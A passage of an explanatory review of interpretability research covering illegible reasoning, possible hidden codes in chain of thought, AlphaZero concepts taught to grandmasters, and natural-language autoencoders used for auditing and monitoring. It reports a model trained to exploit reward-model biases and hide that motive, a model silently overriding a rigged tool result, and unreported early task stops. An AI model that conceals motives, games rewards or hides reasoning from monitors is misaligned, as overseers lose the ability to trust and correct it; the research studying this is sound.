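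They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the best possible reward, and conclude that readable reasoning may have to be sacrificed for performance. The conclusion is stronger than the proof supports, because they measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, like the penalty on a verbalizer's language:

drift = Σ P(text) · log( P(text) / π(text) )

Here P is the probability of a piece of reasoning and its answer in human language, and π is the probability that the model assigns to it. Suppose people answer a question wrongly 10% of the time, and the model answers it wrongly with probability q. Ignoring differences in the reasoning, wrong answers add 0.1 · log(0.1/q) to the drift. This is 0.46 if q is one in a thousand and 1.15 if q is one in a million. It grows without limit as q approaches zero, so a model that reasoned in perfect English and was always right would have infinite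 drift.

Sullivan and Koller reply that if people usually fail at a task, but a model writes ordinary human reasoning and then answers correctly, the reasoning must have changed in meaning. But a few people may solve the task and explain it clearly, and a model could learn to write like them.

### Codes between agents

Experiments with programs that have to communicate show that reward can produce meaningful codes. Sullivan and Koller describe how Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) trained simple agents from scratch to reach goals together. The agents had only abstract symbols to communicate with, and they developed a code in which symbols could combine into larger messages. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues trained language models to play games in which one model had to tell another which thing it meant, and some existing words changed meaning.

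In these games, a signal helps only if another agent responds to it correctly. The same is true of the private conventions that a verbalizer and its reconstructor can develop. In reasoning text, the same model is both writer and reader, so there is no second agent whose mistakes would show that a word is meaningless. The model can also carry information forward in its activations as well as in its text, which makes it even harder to tell whether a strange word has any function.

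### Testing whether the words carry content

If a word matters to the model's reasoning, removing it should make the model less accurate. Researchers can also paraphrase the reasoning to look for a hidden code, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their explanations.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early paraphrase test. The researchers reworded the beginning of a model's reasoning, let the model continue from there and checked whether it reached the same answer. They found no sign that the model's accuracy depended much on a hidden code. But that model predates the ones with the strange vocabulary, so the test would have to be repeated on them.

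The best-known removal test has a serious problem, because some of the illegibility it studied may have come from how the model was hosted. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found in 2025 that reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages, and that removing them considerably reduces accuracy. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated part of the study, using the open model DeepSeek-R1 and the same 100 science questions but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5. The share of correct answers rose from 37% to 41%. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

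Much of R1's gibberish therefore probably came from a badly configured host rather than from anything it had learned. Jose largely accepted this, but replied that illegible reasoning might still help a model more than no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would help most. That remains possible, because the rerun compared two hosts and did not test the effect of removing the strange passages.

Another check is to replace a model's reasoning with its reasoning about a different problem. Sullivan and Koller did this with small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen that they had trained on school maths problems. In one Llama model trained by reinforcement learning, the probability of the original answer fell by an average of 0.69. The models clearly use what they write, but the swap also replaced the numbers and every ordinary word, so it doesn't show that unusual wording matters.

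### Can anyone else read them?

A term with a stable meaning should work in more than one context. This was the main issue in a 2022 dispute over OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which often produced nonsense when asked for a picture containing text. Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis reported that one such phrase, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", produced pictures of birds when used as a prompt, and suggested that the program had a hidden vocabulary. Critics replied that such phrases gave inconsistent results, especially when combined with other words. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" also looks like a scientific name for a bird, so the program may have been responding to familiar fragments.

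By this standard, "watchers" does better than "illusions". An informal experiment also counts against some of the stranger words o3 favours, which it seems to have learned to treat as filler. A user scattered words such as "disclaim" and "marinade" through a request for a puzzle, and o3 ignored them. When the user substituted other random words, o3 remarked on them and they influenced its output.

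Sullivan and Koller tested whether separately trained models develop the same language. They cut a model's reasoning off at ten points and had other models guess its answer from the text before each cut, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning learned from worked solutions. This held with both ordinary chat models and copies trained the same way with different random choices as readers. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn when to stop writing, showed almost no difference when chat models were the readers. But its copies trained by reinforcement learning were better at guessing each other's answers than those trained on worked solutions.

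Sullivan and Koller conclude that each Llama and Gemma run developed its own linguistic habits. They may be right, but reinforcement learning could also have made the models worse at reading. Their examples are clumsy English rather than jargon. In one, Llama writes that "the total cost of the dog is $100" when the $100 is for grooming, and still gets the right answer. The phrase may have taken on a new meaning for Llama, or the model, which is very small, may have made a mistake.

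A more direct test of invented terms would be to ask a fresh copy of the model to define them, first alone and then in a passage, but none of these studies reports doing this. If the copy could define "window" only with the passage, the model would be using ordinary shorthand that context explains. If the copy could also define the word alone, and a version from before reinforcement learning could not, training would have given the word a new meaning.

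### Names for the task

Even the terms that pass such tests mostly name things outside the model. The card-game jargon refers to cells, columns and moves, while o3's "watchers" and "scoreboard" refer to whoever may be checking its work. A model needs some internal representation of a card to write about it, but that doesn't make "9♥-window" a report on the model's processing.

The closest exceptions in the card game are outbursts of frustration. The model writes "verdammt" (German for "damn") after one failed plan and a long "AAAARGH" after another. Anthropic saw more of these outbursts while training this model than while training Claude Opus 4.8. They may reflect an internal state, but people write the same things when they are stuck, and neither word is new.

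Anthropic reports finding some states inside the model that didn't appear in its reasoning. In some cases the model stopped a task early, and its activations suggested that the reason was fatigue or a shortage of tokens, but it mentioned neither. Anthropic found these cases by examining the activations, not by decoding jargon.

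## Whether people learn or achieve anything with these descriptions

An accurate name for a model's internal state is useful only if it helps someone understand or do something. The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from a chess experiment that used no names. Anthropic's safety work provides the best evidence that written descriptions of activations are useful, but its main experiment tested AI agents instead of people.

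### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles.

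Before each move, AlphaZero explores many continuations and picks the most promising. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the chosen line of play with those along a worse one. They looked for a vector that gives the better line a higher score at every step. The scores are calculated as for the flattery direction. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) on the better line and (1, 4) on the worse one. The vector (1, 0) scores the better line 3 and the worse one 1, so it passes. The vector (0, 1) scores them 1 and 4, so it fails. The researchers favored vectors with small entries, which leaves most entries at zero. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the better line has to score lower instead.

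Each vector that passes is a candidate concept. Its examples are other positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's choice from a worse line.

To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, disagreed about the best move. They also focused on two late layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than human games did. In one layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games.

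Many candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another program could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on less than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of the examples, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

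The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. A concept that passes the second filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but some player may still have thought of it before. The researchers accept that a new concept may be a familiar idea in an unfamiliar setting.

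Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
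| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle that illustrates what there was to learn, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king slightly weaker, so AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and two of the four new ones afterward.

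### How strong the chess evidence is

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, but the reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. Given these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 times its standard error, rather than the 7 times that the published figures imply. The improvement is probably still real, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

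A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of players who studied other positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play slow, unnatural-looking moves, and then looked for such moves in the last round. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They think it is less likely with top players, who routinely look for surprising ideas, but they call the study only a proof of concept.

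The student program did have a comparison, and it learned much more from a concept's examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But training on the examples also made it better at random positions, so the examples must have taught it something general as well. The same could be true of the grandmasters. Researchers could check by teaching each player one concept, then testing them on that concept and on another they hadn't studied.

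It is also unclear how many such concepts there are. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people could learn, or they may just have discarded information that the network no longer needed to choose a move.

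### Learning a concept without a word for it

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters each concept only through positions and AlphaZero's continuations, without naming or describing it, partly to avoid errors that a written explanation might introduce. They think top players are good enough at spotting patterns to do without new language, but that machine concepts in other fields may require it.

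The researchers had trouble describing the concepts. They summarised one as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would do little to help a player choose a move. They point out that any description in ordinary words will resemble existing ideas, and suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, people can learn a concept from a machine without a word for it. This weakens the case for coining words, at least for experts who can study good examples. A word could still help afterwards, because without one a grandmaster who has learned a concept has no short way to mention it to another player or to ask whether a new position is an example of it. Even the researchers find it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common, so it is difficult to check whether a player has learned AlphaZero's concept or a similar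 one.

In principle, it is easy to test whether a word helps. Researchers could have two groups study the same positions and give only one group a name and definition for the concept. They could then compare how well members of each group solve new puzzles and teach the concept to someone else.

### Models that teach

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the chess paper, suggests interactive teaching as a next step. Kim and colleagues develop this idea for language models under the name "agentic interpretability". They want the model to track what a person knows and to offer help without waiting for that person to ask the right question.

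Their main example is an imaginary version of AlphaZero that can talk. It notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The player can ask questions. A trained word for what a model considers a good answer could play the same role in a conversation with a language model.

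Kim and colleagues propose to measure understanding by prediction. After talking to the model about its idea of a good answer, a person would read new answers and guess which ones the model rates highly. If the person learns that the model rates flowery answers highly, and this is true, their guesses should match the model's ratings better than they did before the conversation. Where nobody can check the concept directly, researchers could measure a practical result, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

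This is a better test of understanding than asking people whether an explanation sounds right, but it is difficult to run. The person's replies shape the lesson, so each person receives a different one. People are also expensive to recruit and differ in what they already know. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people while developing a method, though the eventual aim is to teach people.

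Using language models in place of people to test coined words is risky, because a model can respond correctly to a word when most people would not know what it meant, as with machine-only synonyms such as "lack". *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which develops predictive models for AI agents to read, also uses language models to judge how interpretable its results are, and acknowledges that it is unclear how well this measures what people would understand.

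Another difficulty, according to Kim and colleagues, is that models often don't know why they behave as they do, just as native speakers can use grammar correctly without being able to explain its rules. The researchers hope a person and a model could work out the explanation together, with the person proposing cases and the model showing how it would respond.

A deceptive model could also teach people something false. Kim and colleagues therefore think that directly inspecting a model's internals may suit safety-critical work better. They also imagine questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, so that a false account might conflict with what the researchers can see. The paper argues for this kind of research and reports no results with people.

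### A description that led to faulty training data

Researchers have used descriptions of activations to solve a practical problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder to these conversations. In one, the explanations indicated that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

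They then searched for language names in the explanations of five conversations that each switched to a different language. The language the model would switch to came up well before the model wrote in it, while other foreign languages were hardly mentioned, so the names were unlikely to be random.

The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. A model trained on such examples might learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. They later found examples like this in the training data.

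The case is persuasive because the explanations led to a prediction about the training data that the researchers could check without relying on the explanations. It is weaker evidence that the explanations were necessary, since someone who saw Russian replies to English prompts might have suspected mismatched training data anyway. Finding the data also doesn't prove that it caused the problem. Proving that would require retraining the model without the mismatched data.

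In another case, researchers rigged Opus 4.6's calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The researchers followed up on this by tracing which features had influenced the reply, and found that the model's own earlier result had influenced it more than the tool's.

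### An audit carried out by AI agents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test of whether the explanations help an investigator. The test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

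The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and use tools that differed between versions of the experiment. To win, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting recognised biases, so noticing the chocolate was not enough.

Anthropic reports that the agents won 12% to 15% of the time when they had the explanations but not the training data. Without the explanations, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found explanations that connected this with "known reward model biases". Features from a sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the reason for them.

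This is a large relative improvement, but the agents with explanations still failed at least 85% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 72% to 80% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

Several details limit what the result says about other models:

- The explanations raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data, but not of agents that could search only the documents from the first stage. For those agents, a simple search soon found the fake study.
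- The explanations didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found.
- The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the motive, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick.
- Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two researchers checked its grading on 22 reports and adjusted the instructions until it agreed with them.

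The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned from the same invented documents. It might have recognised chocolate in an activation and supplied the rest of the explanation from its own training. An auditor needn't care, since the motive is real either way, but the difference matters if the explanation is supposed to describe what that activation contained.

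Both the investigator and the grader were AI systems, so the experiment doesn't measure what people can do with the explanations. People might do better, because they could be more sceptical of false claims, or worse, because they can't read hundreds of explanations as quickly. The people in the language-switching case were the specialists who built the tool, and nobody tried to solve the same problem without it.

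### Use in monitoring

Anthropic nevertheless uses tools of this kind. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that methods for translating activations into text are forming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

People want such monitors partly because some models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor can be useful even if many of its claims are wrong, as long as it directs people to conversations worth checking. A name for an internal state has to meet a higher standard, because people won't check it each time they use it.

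Natural language autoencoders also need so much computation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens.

### Can people predict a model from its labels?

The prediction test that Kim and colleagues propose would also work for feature labels. Researchers could give people a label and ask them which new passages will activate the feature, or what the model will write when someone turns the feature up. One group should receive the correct label, another a plausible but wrong one, and a third no label. Without the last two groups, researchers couldn't tell whether good predictions came from the label, the passages themselves, or common sense.

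In the studies of automatic labelling described earlier, people only rated the labels or descriptions. These ratings measure whether a label seems right to the rater, but not whether it helps anyone predict what the model will do. Language models made most of the predictions in those studies.

A plausible label could leave people worse off than no label. Anyone who trusted the "days of the week" label that Huang and colleagues tested would confidently and wrongly expect the neuron to activate on "Thursday", whereas someone without the label might be unsure. Synonyms such as "comprehensive" carry the same risk, because readers might expect the word to produce longer answers, when it made Gemma's slightly shorter.

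Explanations from natural language autoencoders are especially hard to judge by plausibility, because their false claims usually fit the subject of the text. A study of these explanations should therefore measure how confident people are as well as how accurate they are, since an explanation that made people more confident without making them more accurate would do harm.

### Which new words researchers use

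The research on these methods shows no sign that researchers have adopted a term coined by a model for regular use in their own work. Dadfar's study gives "Echoflux" and "SyntaxMatrix" as examples of what models write, and Hewitt and colleagues report "lack" as a finding about synonyms. The closest case is "glint", an ordinary word from models' self-examinations that Dadfar used to build and name a steering direction.

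The new terms that researchers do use are generally their own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, use "answer thrashing" for cases where Opus 4.6 keeps giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its written calculations keep arriving at 24. The term describes behaviour that anyone can see in the text. When the researchers' autoencoder helped them find faulty training data or a hidden motive, the useful words were ones they already knew, such as "Russian" and "reward model".
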